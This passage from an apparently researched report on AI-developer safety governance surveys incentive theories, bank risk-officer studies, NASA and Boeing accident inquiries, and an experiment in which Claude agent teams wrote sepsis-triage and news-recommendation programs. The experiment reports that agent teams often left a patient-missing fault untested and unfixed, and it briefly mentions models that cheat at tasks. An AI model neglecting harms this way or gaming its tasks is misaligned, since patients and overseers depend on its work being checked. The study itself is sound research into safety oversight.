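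The company can tie rewards only to the final decision, because outsiders cannot verify evidence and a contract that paid for it would be unenforceable. This is a problem when the investigator is neutral. The plan stands whether the investigator finds nothing or finds strong evidence on both sides, so the reward is the same.

Suppose each search costs K and has a 40 per cent chance of finding something, and the company rewards the investigator whenever the plan changes. One search earns the reward 40 per cent of the time. Two searches earn it only if exactly one succeeds, which happens 48 per cent of the time. The second search therefore adds only 8 percentage points, so the reward must be at least 12.5K to justify its cost. On average the company then pays 6K for work that costs 2K. An investigator who sees the first result before starting the second search also has a reason to stop after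 a success, because a second finding would cancel the reward.

Now suppose the company hires two advocates and rewards each only if the decision goes her way. Each wins 24 per cent of the time, when she finds something and her opponent doesn't. A reward of about 4.2K is enough to make her search, and the company pays only 2K on average for the two combined.

The saving from using advocates depends heavily on how often searches find evidence. If each search succeeds only 10 per cent of the time, a neutral investigator who commits to both searches in advance costs 2.25K, hardly more than two advocates cost. Advocacy is therefore most useful when there is probably evidence for both sides, as in a dispute over how strict a filter should be, and less useful in the search for a rare and catastrophic fault.

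The original argument for advocates is much weaker if a company can judge the quality of evidence for itself, because it could then pay for good evidence, whatever the decision. However, *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to such contracts and finds that partisan agents still cost less to hire than impartial ones. If that holds for safety work, a company should not mind employing people who are openly worried about its models.

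Beniers and colleagues add a complication that safety staff might recognise. Suppose both teams investigate at the same time, and the product team finds early evidence for a looser launch. The safety team can then at best restore the original plan, so it has no reason to keep investigating unless the company rewards it for restoring that plan. But if the company rewards the safety team when the original plan stands, the team may collect the reward without investigating.

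The proposed solution is for the two sides to take turns, as when spending ministries prepare their budget proposals and the finance ministry then looks for cuts. The company can set the second side's reward after seeing the first side's case. This resembles a release gate where the product team presents its evidence and the safety team then tries to answer it. Taking turns slows the decision or, if time is short, means that each side investigates less.

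### When an independent veto fails

Advocates can only argue about a decision that someone else makes. In *Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009), the independent party can refuse. The paper appeared after banks had lost heavily on risky credit, often with a risk department in place.

A trader chooses between two assets, and a risk manager approves or rejects the choice. Both assets are worth the same on average, but one is riskier and pays more if it succeeds. The trader shares in gains but not in losses, so she prefers the riskier asset. Before she chooses, both see a signal about which asset will succeed, which is correct with probability p, above one half. After she chooses, the risk manager learns the cost of tying up the bank's capital in her asset, and he approves if his expected reward exceeds that cost.

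When the signal favours the safer asset, the trader follows it if:

p · F(p·h₂) · g₂ > (1 − p) · F((1 − p)·h₁) · g₁

Here g₁ and g₂ are the trader's rewards if the riskier or the safer asset succeeds, and h₁ and h₂ are the risk manager's. F(x) is the probability that the cost of capital is below x, so F(p·h₂) is the chance that the risk manager approves the safer asset. Each side of the inequality is therefore the chance of success times the chance of approval times the trader's reward.

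Suppose the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the risk manager gets 0.5 from any success. If nobody could refuse her, the trader would follow the signal only while the riskier asset paid her less than 2.3 times as much as the safer one. With the risk manager, she follows it until the ratio reaches 5.4, because she expects him to refuse the riskier asset more often and so seldom finds it worth proposing.

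Landier and colleagues show that this protection weakens when the trader's reward rises more steeply with success, when the riskier asset becomes even riskier, or when the signal is less reliable. If the signal in the example were right only 60 per cent of the time, the trader would ignore it once the ratio reached 2.25.

The protection also weakens if the risk manager shares in the gains. If he gets twice as much from the riskier asset as from the safer one, the limit of 5.4 falls to 2.7. At an AI developer, safety staff whose stock rises in value with every successful launch would be in a similar position.

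Independence can also fail when a trader offers the risk manager favours, such as a better-paid career on the trading side, in return for his approval. Suppose the riskier asset pays her 3 and the safer one pays her 1. Without favours she chooses the safer one. If she can promise him 0.375 for approving the riskier one, his chance of approving it rises from 15 to 52.5 per cent, and she does better by choosing it, even after paying him. The wider the gap between what the trader and the risk manager stand to gain, the more often such deals defeat the veto. A company that keeps its risk manager's pay flat to protect his independence therefore also makes him cheaper to win over.

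The bank can strengthen the veto by charging more for capital when the signal about an asset is unfavorable. A large enough charge always makes the trader follow the signal. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a rule that raises the standard for approval whenever tests find a warning sign. According to Landier and colleagues, some banks had no such charge. UBS, for example, passed its cheap funding on to its traders without adjusting the price for how they used it.

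### Veto, embedding and separation

In these theories, much of a veto's effect comes before anyone uses it. The safety team studies the AI model more closely because its findings will affect the decision, and the product team proposes something safer because it expects a refusal. But a veto gives a team less power than the right to decide in Aghion and Tirole's theory, because the team can block a plan but can't choose the alternative. A veto therefore probably affects effort less than the table suggests.

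The other three theories support separation more strongly than Aghion and Tirole's does. A separate department is likely to develop aims further from the executive's, which lowers α. The executive then checks its advice more closely, and the department works less hard because it expects to be overruled. A department that is both separate and purely advisory could end up with less real authority than it had inside research. This suggests that a company separating its safety team should also give it some formal power.

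A specialist embedded in a product team may come to share its aims, which gives the team's manager more reason to follow her advice without checking it. But if her rewards depend on the launch, she has a reason to let a dangerous plan through, just as a risk manager with a share of the profits does. Embedding therefore seems best suited to problems that engineers also want to solve, such as a model that cheats at its tasks, and least suited to final approval. A company could embed the specialists who fix models while keeping those who approve them outside the product teams.

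Several assumptions behind these conclusions are doubtful at an AI developer. The theories assume that the possible payoffs and their probabilities are known, even when nobody yet knows which option is best. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, an informed party learns the value of every option exactly. Safety tests don't provide that knowledge, and nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a kind of accident that has never happened.

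Evidence at an AI developer is also harder to agree on than the theories assume. Two competent researchers can look at the same strange behaviour and disagree about whether it is a warning or a flaw in the test, and a team can choose which tests to run. An advocate may therefore win by presenting weak evidence well. The theory of Beniers and colleagues, which assumes that investigators cannot forge or hide what they find, rules this out.

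Real release decisions also come one after another. A safety lead who refuses a launch this month will need the product team's help next month, so she may save her objections for more serious problems. Repeated decisions can also help her. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a patient superior could build a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which would encourage them to keep investigating.

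The default outcome when nobody knows enough is just as important. In Aghion and Tirole's theory the parties then do nothing, but an AI developer with an announced date will probably launch. The 23 to 32 per cent of cases in the table where nobody is informed would then be launches that nobody understood. In Landier and colleagues' model, the risk manager must approve a purchase. A company is therefore better protected against ignorance if it requires a safety team's signature than if it only lets the team object.

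All four theories also leave out rival companies. Bouvard and Lee (2016), in *Risk Management Failures*, study financial firms racing each other to trading opportunities, where time pressure makes risk management more expensive. Each firm that abandons it increases the pressure on the others, so all of them may abandon it even though they would be collectively better off keeping it. If AI developers are in a similar race, a company could arrange its safety team well and still find the arrangement too slow to keep.

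## Statistical studies and experiments on departmental power

There are too few leading AI developers for a statistical test of whether a powerful safety team prevents harm. The closest evidence comes from banks, where risk managers have a similar job. Listed US banks disclose what their best-paid executives earn, so researchers can use pay to estimate a risk officer's standing. The financial crisis of 2007–2008 revealed which banks had taken dangerous risks.

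Reverse causation makes these comparisons hard to interpret. A strong risk department may make a bank cautious, but a cautious bank may also be more likely to appoint a strong risk officer. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare departments without controlling how they gained their power.

### An index of risk managers' power

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They searched the companies' filings for 1994 to 2009 and recorded six facts about each company in each year.

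| Component | What it records | Average over all companies and years |
|---|---|---|
| Chief risk officer | Whether one official oversees risk across the whole company | 80.6% had one |
| Executive rank | Whether the risk officer is an executive officer | 40.2% |
| Top-five pay | Whether the risk officer is among the five best-paid executives | 20.5% |
| Pay ratio | The risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a percentage of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
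| Committee experience | Whether an independent director on the board's risk committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Committee activity | Whether that committee met more often than the average for the year | 43.9% |

They combined the six components into one index using principal component analysis, which gives the most weight to components that tend to rise and fall together. This meant they didn't have to decide which component matters most.

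The pay ratio is often an estimate, because companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, and the risk officer was one of them in about a fifth of cases. For other risk officers, the researchers took the ratio for the fifth-best-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point. If a company had no risk officer, they used the chief financial officer's pay where it was public. These substitutes probably overstate the standing of weak risk officers, which should make a real effect harder to find. The results grew stronger when the researchers set the ratio to zero for companies without a risk officer.

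They then compared the index with the next year's tail risk, the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7 per cent a day. When a company's index rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely values spread, its tail risk was 13.2 per cent lower, which would reduce the average to about 4.1 per cent a day. Comparing companies with one another gave a smaller difference of 5.4 per cent.

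Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 also had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis. An index one standard deviation higher was associated with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. These companies' shares did better in the crisis years but not in ordinary years, so investors seem to have placed little value on their risk controls until the crisis. The link between a high index and holding fewer risky mortgage securities disappeared once the researchers accounted for how heavily the very largest companies had bought them.

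### Did caution come first?

Ellul and Yerramilli point out that reverse causation could bias their results in either direction. Cautious companies may choose both low risks and strong risk officers, which would exaggerate the officers' effect. But companies that plan to take large risks may hire strong risk officers because they need them, which would hide that effect.

To see which was more likely, they looked at what happened after Russia's 1998 financial crisis. The companies with the worst losses that year did not go on to strengthen their risk functions more than others did, and they still had weaker ones in the following decade. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is fairly fixed, which makes the objection stronger.

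The researchers first addressed this by comparing each company with itself in other years. This removes the influence of anything permanent about a company, including its culture, and the link between the index and tail risk remained. But a company's attitude toward risk can change. After a bad scare, for example, a board might promote the risk officer and sell risky assets in the same month, and the promotion would seem to have caused the sale.

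Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a company's risk function without reflecting a change in that company's own attitude to risk. Most companies had strengthened their risk functions between 1998 and 2000, so the researchers used the average increase at other companies of similar size to predict each company's later index. The predicted index was still associated with lower tail risk. This method, called an instrumental variable, works only if the other companies' choices affect a company's losses solely through its own risk function. That is plausible but uncertain, because companies of similar size also share regulators and markets. A further test, which accounted for each company's tail risk in the previous two years, gave a similar result. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes cannot explain all of their findings.

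It is also unclear which part of the index matters. When the researchers replaced it with the pay ratio and a separate measure of the board committee's quality, the committee measure accounted for most of the lower losses in the crisis, and the pay ratio for the higher profits. Over the longer period, companies with a higher pay ratio had lower tail risk, but neither measure was significant when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. The evidence on pay is the least certain part of the study, so it is a weak reason for a board to raise its risk officer's salary.

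The index tended to be lower where the chief executive had been in office longer, and higher where more directors were independent. So a risk officer's power seems to depend partly on who is above them, as the third view of safety teams would predict.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

The index leaves out the reporting line, which a company can change more easily than its culture. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares how US banks were organised in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. It covers 372 banks but has details of reporting lines for only 85, most of them larger banks.

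Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than the rest, depending on which other factors the researchers allowed for. When the risk officer reported to the chief executive, returns were 28 to 37 points lower than at the rest. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who is pursuing growth may neglect the concerns of a subordinate whose job is to limit risk.

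This apparently strong support for independence rests on very few banks. Seven of the 85 had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive, so one or two unusual banks could produce much of the result. The estimates are also suspiciously large. Together they imply a gap of at least 52 percentage points between the two arrangements, when the average bank in this group lost 26 per cent. A reporting line is unlikely to matter that much on its own, so the estimates probably reflect other differences between the banks.

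Aebi and colleagues measured reporting lines before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused them. But careful banks may have been more likely to let their risk officers report to the board. The researchers acknowledge this problem and say they had no valid instrumental variable to address it. They did control for how badly each bank had suffered in 1998, and the result held among the 75 banks that had existed then.

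Their other results give less support to formal independence. Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no significant difference to returns. Banks with more independent directors did no better, and in some comparisons did worse. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns unless the committee met often. On the researchers' simplest estimate, a committee had to meet at least seven times a year to be associated with higher returns, and the average committee met about four times.

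The two studies also differ on financial expertise. Ellul and Yerramilli count financial experience on the risk committee as a strength. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more directors from finance tended to do worse in the crisis, but the difference was significant in only some of their comparisons.

### When the law requires a risk officer

A change in US law later gave researchers a better way to separate cause from effect. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the crisis, required listed bank holding companies with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee. Those with at least $50 billion also had to appoint a chief risk officer. Some companies already had both. The others acted mainly because they had to, so their own caution is less likely to explain what happened next.

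Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, used data on 94 companies from 2005 to 2015 to test whether a risk committee or a risk officer reduced risk. They compared the change in risk at companies that the law forced to add one with the change at companies that had already complied. They also compared companies somewhat above and somewhat below each of the law's thresholds. Neither method showed that a committee or a risk officer reduced risk, and the first gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it.

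Risk fell after the Act, but the new committees and officers do not seem to have caused the decline. The Act introduced other measures, including stress tests, which check whether a bank could survive a severe downturn.

These findings conflict less with Ellul and Yerramilli's than they seem to. The Act created a post, whereas the index mainly measures how senior and well paid its holder is and how active the board's committee is. Ellul and Yerramilli had already raised the possibility that a company that appoints a risk officer only to satisfy the law may give the officer little power. The definitions also differ, since Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted only executives with "risk" in their job title, while Ellul and Yerramilli accepted, for example, a chief lending officer with company-wide responsibility. The later study covered 94 companies, so it could also have missed a modest effect.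 It does not test Aebi and colleagues' result, because the researchers could not tell from public biographies whom each officer reported to.

Balasubramanyan and colleagues summarise two other discouraging studies. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks which hired a chief risk officer between 1995 and 2010 then took more risk, as measured by their use of derivatives. They attributed this to moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to act less responsibly afterwards. Hines and Peters (2015) concluded that the risk committees financial institutions set up voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 were largely symbolic.

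*Risk governance* found a more favourable result at bank holding companies after regulators had raised their standards. Performance improved at companies whose boards adopted practices for setting how much risk to accept, and these practices were also strongly related to tail risk. Together, the bank studies give more support to having a senior risk officer with an active board than to merely creating the post. An AI developer that appoints a head of safety to satisfy a regulator would probably gain little from the title alone.

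### Marketing departments as a comparison

If firms with powerful departments of any kind tend to perform better, the bank findings may have little to do with risk. In *Marketing Department Power and Firm Performance*, Feng, Morgan and Rego (2015) studied 612 listed US firms between 1993 and 2008, estimating the marketing department's power from the number, rank and pay of marketing executives in top management. Firms with more powerful marketing departments had higher short-term profits and better shareholder returns later. The firms' ability to build and use assets such as brands and customer relationships accounted for part of the relationship.

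Reverse causation is possible here too, since a firm that sells well may promote its marketers. But even if marketing's power caused the results, marketing and safety would differ in who benefits. Marketing benefits the firm, which can see the results. A bank's risk department also protects shareholders, so researchers can look for its effects in share prices. An AI safety team may mostly prevent harm to people outside the company, so a developer could weaken the team without affecting its own profits.

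### Status and speaking up

*Making It Safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) examined whether people lower in a hierarchy feel safe raising concerns, which studies of whole companies cannot show. It surveyed 1,440 staff in 23 neonatal intensive care units, where the professions have a clear order of status. Doctors felt safest speaking up about problems and mistakes, followed by nurses and then respiratory therapists. The differences were smaller in units whose leaders invited and valued other people's contributions. Staff who felt safer also participated more in efforts to improve care.

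The survey measured people's feelings only once, so it cannot show whether staff became bolder because their leaders were inviting or saw their leaders as more inviting because they were already bold. If the pattern holds at AI developers, a safety specialist whose profession ranks below research engineering may keep quiet even when she has a formal right to object.

*When Power Makes Others Speechless* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2013) reports three experiments with small teams working on shared problems. The researchers made some leaders feel more powerful, for example by asking them to write about a time when they had power over someone. These leaders talked more, and their teams communicated less openly and performed worse. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers reminded leaders that other members could contribute to the team's success.

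Because the researchers chose which leaders would feel powerful, reverse causation is not a problem. But the teams were temporary, and nobody's career depended on the outcome. Independent confirmation would also be useful, because in 2025 Harvard revoked Gino's tenure after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in four other papers, which she denies.

### Teams of AI agents

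Researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impractical with a company's staff. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to single agents and to teams of agents, then reorganised the teams in various ways. The subjects were Anthropic's Claude models, so the results are at most suggestive about people.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. Under the instructions, the program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just 27 of them would bring the average cost to $1,445. Their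 safety score was the percentage of sepsis cases that the program caught.

The study compared a single agent that did the whole job with a basic team, in which a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave each to a coder. The coders could not message one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, the team scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent. With the less capable Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point.

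The other software task was to write a program that recommended 50 news articles, attracting as many views as possible while avoiding misinformation. The safety score was the percentage of recommended articles that were not misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on this task, at three points, so a model's gap on one task was a poor guide to its gap on the other.

The researchers tried three main changes to the team. They added a group chat, had the manager write a safety document before dividing up the work, or had the manager appoint one coder as safety lead. The safety lead was responsible for the finished program's safety and could change any file, including other coders' files. The table gives the gain in safety score over the basic team, in percentage points.

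| Arrangement | Sepsis, Mythos Preview | Sepsis, Opus 4.7 | Sepsis, Opus 4.6 | Sepsis, all five models | News, all five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with lead and document | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 31.8 | 8.5 |

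Combining a lead with a document worked most reliably. The lead alone did well on the sepsis task, but its gain of 1.5 points on the news task could easily be chance. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help on either task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. On the sepsis task, neither telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety nor making coders report their concerns to the manager was effective.

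Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else, though they would have dealt with it if alone. To test this, they had another AI model read the transcripts of the sepsis task and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it.

A mediation analysis then estimated how much of the difference between single agents and basic teams remained after allowing for the steps that might explain it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher. Allowing for whether anyone tested the program reduced the difference to 18.4 points, and also allowing for whether anyone discovered the harm reduced it to 16.8. Most of the gap was associated with whether an agent tried to repair the fault; adding that step reduced the difference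 to 3.9 points.

The same three behaviours accounted for 76 per cent of the gain from the safety lead, but only 6 per cent of the gain from the document. The document seems to have made the agents more cautious about their own parts of the program without leading them to check the whole. That would explain why the two measures worked better together.

The analysis has limits. The researchers assigned the arrangements at random, so they can conclude that the arrangements changed the scores. They did not assign the testing, discovery or fixing, so another difference between runs could explain part of the pattern. The AI model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final result, although it had to support each judgement with a quotation. On the news task, accounting for the three behaviours reduced the single agent's advantage only from 12.4 to 10.4 points.

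A third set of tasks used a more independent safety role. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful projects such as evading sanctions, and an AI judge scored the proposals' ethics. An ethics lead who had authority over the team but came from outside the usual chain of command raised the score of teams using Opus 4.1, an older model, above that of a single agent. For some other models, the team's score was already close to the single agent's without this lead.

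None of the agents had a bonus or promotion that depended on the launch, and all of them worked towards the same goals. The experiment therefore tests whether somebody takes responsibility for the whole product, and leaves out the conflict of interest that defeats the risk manager in Landier and colleagues' theory. The result is a reason to appoint a safety lead with the power to make repairs, even in a team where everyone means well. It cannot show whether that lead could resist a head of product.

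### Using these designs at an AI developer

A study like Ellul and Yerramilli's could show whether developers with more powerful safety teams have fewer serious incidents, but it would need many more developers, public information about the pay and rank of their safety leaders, and an agreed measure of harm. It would also have to account for the likelihood that a safety team that looks harder for incidents finds and reports more of them, which could make a developer with a weak team appear to be the safest.

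Balasubramanyan and colleagues' approach could work if a law applied only to developers above a certain size. However, few companies would be near the threshold, and the comparison would show the effect of complying with the law, not of how much power a company then gave its safety staff.

A survey like Nembhard and Edmondson's is much easier to run. A developer could ask its staff every few months whether they feel able to object to a launch, and compare the answers from before and after a reorganisation. This would reveal a loss of confidence early, but it would not show whether objections change decisions, which fieldwork is better suited to finding out.

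A developer could also borrow the random assignment that Srinivasan and colleagues used with AI agents. It might randomly choose half of a group of similar small projects, give each of those a safety lead with the right to make repairs, and count the faults fixed in each half before release. That would largely remove the problem of reverse causation, because chance would determine which projects got a lead, rather than how cautious their managers were or how risky the projects were. The developer could not test a veto over a flagship model this way, because a company makes only a few such decisions a year and is unlikely to leave any of them to chance.

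## What accident inquiries found about safety departments

The studies of banks compare outcomes but include little detail about what safety staff did or failed to do in the weeks before a disaster. Official inquiries into major accidents can provide that detail, because investigators read internal documents and question the people involved. Some of the best-documented cases come from aerospace and oil. Former OpenAI staff have cited nuclear and aviation practice as models for AI developers.

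### Challenger and the "silent safety program"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a solid rocket booster, and hot gas escaped through it. The contractor Morton Thiokol made the booster motors, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. The night before the launch, Thiokol engineers warned that cold weather could stiffen the O-rings. Thiokol executives and Marshall managers rejected a delay, according to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall.

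The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), often called the Rogers Commission, noticed after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference with Thiokol, and there was none on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown.

NASA's chief engineer had overall responsibility for safety, reliability and quality assurance, and had a headquarters staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle, and another spent a tenth. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety and quality offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for flight. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the development of the hardware. Johnson Space Center had many safety engineers, but they lacked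 expertise in Marshall's hardware.

Marshall's safety workforce also shrank while the number of flights rose. NASA had declared the shuttle "operational" after its test flights and apparently assumed that routine flights needed less checking. Strategic contingencies theory predicts a similar decline in a safety team's standing after a quiet period.

The Commission connected these weaknesses to specific missed warnings. NASA found only one problem with the O-rings in this type of joint in the first nine flights, but from the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had one. Nobody analysed the trend, although trend analysis was a standard task for the safety staff. Marshall's head of reliability said later that, once assembled, "the data just jumps off the page at you". Problem reports also wrongly listed the joint as having a working backup seal, and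 one system still listed it that way five weeks after the accident.

A lack of independence explains only part of this. In 1983 the shuttle programme stopped requiring Marshall and the other project offices to report flight-safety problems to the programme's managers at Johnson. Johnson's director of safety had submitted the change and later described it as an attempt to streamline the system.

The independent Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel had not caught the fault in the booster joint either. Congress had created the panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. It advised NASA on many parts of the shuttle, but the Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the joint. Another panel, whose members came from engineering, project management and the astronaut office, was closer to the work. It met 24 times between 1974 and 1978 and had stopped functioning by 1981. The Commission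 wanted NASA to have both a strong central safety authority and a working panel on flight operations.

### Columbia and the purchase of safety services

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. The shuttle broke up on its return two weeks later, killing all seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had never fully carried out the Rogers Commission's advice.

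NASA set up a headquarters safety office in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere in the agency. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that safety offices at NASA's centres got most of their money from the activities they oversaw. By 2003 NASA still had not centralised the funding. The shuttle programme could decide how much safety work to "buy" from a centre, so the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the people they were checking.

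One official at NASA's Johnson Space Center held four safety roles spread across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters. Before each launch, he organised a review of safety concerns for headquarters. He also advised the programme, so he had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

Safety staff could do little during Columbia's final flight. A group of engineers asked for images of the shuttle in orbit to see whether the foam had damaged it. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove there was a danger without the evidence they needed. Safety staff sat on the relevant teams but were largely silent. The Board observed that they could either approve the programme's analyses or try to win an argument against people who almost always had more information. The programme's managers had what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, because they would have kept effective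 control over decisions even if the safety staff had held more formal power.

In *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld conclude that NASA's safety programme had kept its name while most of its important functions had disappeared or gone to contractors. An organisation chart would not have shown that these functions had left the programme.

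The Board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for schedule or cost. This body would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers, which permit a flight despite an unmet requirement. The Board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

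Besides holding a veto, the proposed authority would control the standards that determine whether a design is acceptable, so it could influence engineers long before a launch. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," board member Stephen Turcotte said in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal.

The Board also blamed decisions made above the level of the shuttle's managers. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes its conclusion that past decisions by the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters had created the budget and schedule pressures. NASA had cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40 per cent in the 1990s. An independent safety office would have faced the same cuts unless someone protected its share, which supports the view that safety arrangements need backing from above.

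### How an independent authority can decay

After the accident, NASA created an Independent Technical Authority and asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to help assess it. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) describes the result. System dynamics simulates how quantities such as workload, staff skill and risk affect one another over time, including through feedback loops, in which a change eventually affects its own cause.

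The researchers began with a simple account of the Columbia accident. When NASA met its launch targets, outsiders expected more launches, which increased the pressure to launch and led to still more launches. Meanwhile, the shuttle seemed safe because safety staff fixed problems, so managers became complacent and cut safety work. Because years could pass before an accident, each cut appeared harmless and encouraged the next. In the researchers' simulation, risk rose and fell in cycles. It rose unnoticed while the programme looked most successful, and the researchers concluded that safety needed the closest examination at those times.

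They then built a larger simulation from nine linked parts, including launch rates, safety budgets, staff experience, the ageing of the shuttles and the authority. They ran it 200 times, randomly varying the settings that described the authority by up to 30 per cent either way.

In more than three-quarters of the runs, the authority succeeded. Its effectiveness rose quickly, declined somewhat as people became complacent, and then levelled off, and risk stayed low for a long time. In the other runs, its effectiveness rose and then collapsed, typically because the authority did not have enough staff, money or support. Accidents became frequent. NASA then put more resources into safety, but by then the authority had lost its credibility, and overworked staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

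The share of successful runs depends on the settings the researchers chose, so it does not estimate the real authority's chances of success. They built the simulation from accident reports, interviews and their own experience of NASA, so its results mostly follow from what they already believed. The simulation is more useful for suggesting which warning signs appear early.

The number of waivers was a late sign of rising risk because it increased noticeably only when risk was already climbing fast. The number of incidents under investigation rose sooner. At first, staff could keep up by working faster. As the backlog grew, they cut corners, their solutions became less effective, and more problems came back to be investigated. However, a low number of open investigations could also mean that problems were not reaching the authority.

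Dulac and colleagues thought one of the most promising early signs was whether the authority could keep attracting the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. They suggested watching the quality of its staff, turnover and job applications. An AI developer could easily track the same things for its safety teams.

The study also found that the authority was not fully independent. Its senior engineers had their own budget and managers, which shielded them from the shuttle programme. But they got most of their information from "trusted agents", who also worked on the projects under review and had no such protection.

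### Boeing's engineers and the regulator

Aircraft makers in the United States do some certification work for their own regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). At Boeing, more than 1,000 employees, called unit members, approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft. The Air Current, an aviation publication, describes them as responsible for approving items on behalf of the FAA. Boeing pays their salaries, although their formal authority comes from the government.

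Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The inquiry by the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives (2020) highlighted a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 per cent of the responding employees who did certification work for the FAA perceived potential undue pressure. The survey shows that the problem existed before the crashes, but it cannot show that pressure caused the faults in the 737 MAX.

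In 2019 Boeing changed its reporting lines so that all its engineers reported up to the chief engineer, who reported to the chief executive. It also created a product safety organisation whose leader reported to both the chief engineer and a new safety committee of the board. In 2021 it separated the administration of the certification unit from the design engineers and the business units, and in 2022 it gave the certification unit's members an ombudsperson.

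Congress had ordered a review by outside experts, who held more than 250 interviews and studied seven employee surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) contains their 27 findings. The panel found that the restructuring had reduced opportunities to interfere with unit members or retaliate against them, but that retaliation was still possible, particularly through decisions about salaries and the ranking of staff for furlough (temporary unpaid leave).

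Employees elsewhere in Boeing had similar worries. Some hesitated to report safety concerns because the managers who decided their pay and promotion might also investigate reports from their own part of the company. Many employees doubted that Boeing's online reporting system was anonymous and preferred to tell their manager, but the panel could not confirm that Boeing tracked and resolved concerns raised with managers.

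The panel also found signs of too much distance. Some unit members outside Washington state felt isolated. In some parts of the company, engineers could not discuss a design openly with unit members while developing it, and the panel thought this might be hampering the engineering.

Executive pay was another weakness, for the reasons Holmstrom and Milgrom give. Product safety accounted for only about 4 per cent of executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

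The panel's evidence has limits. The panel did not investigate the crashes, and some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. It relied mainly on what people said and had no comparable figures from before 2019, so it could not measure how much the new reporting lines achieved. Serious quality problems became public while the panel was still working.

In its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. One allegation was that a Boeing employee from outside the certification unit had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the member had determined that the aircraft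 did not comply. If this is true, product staff were still trying to influence unit members more than two years after Boeing had separated the unit.

### Hopkins on BP

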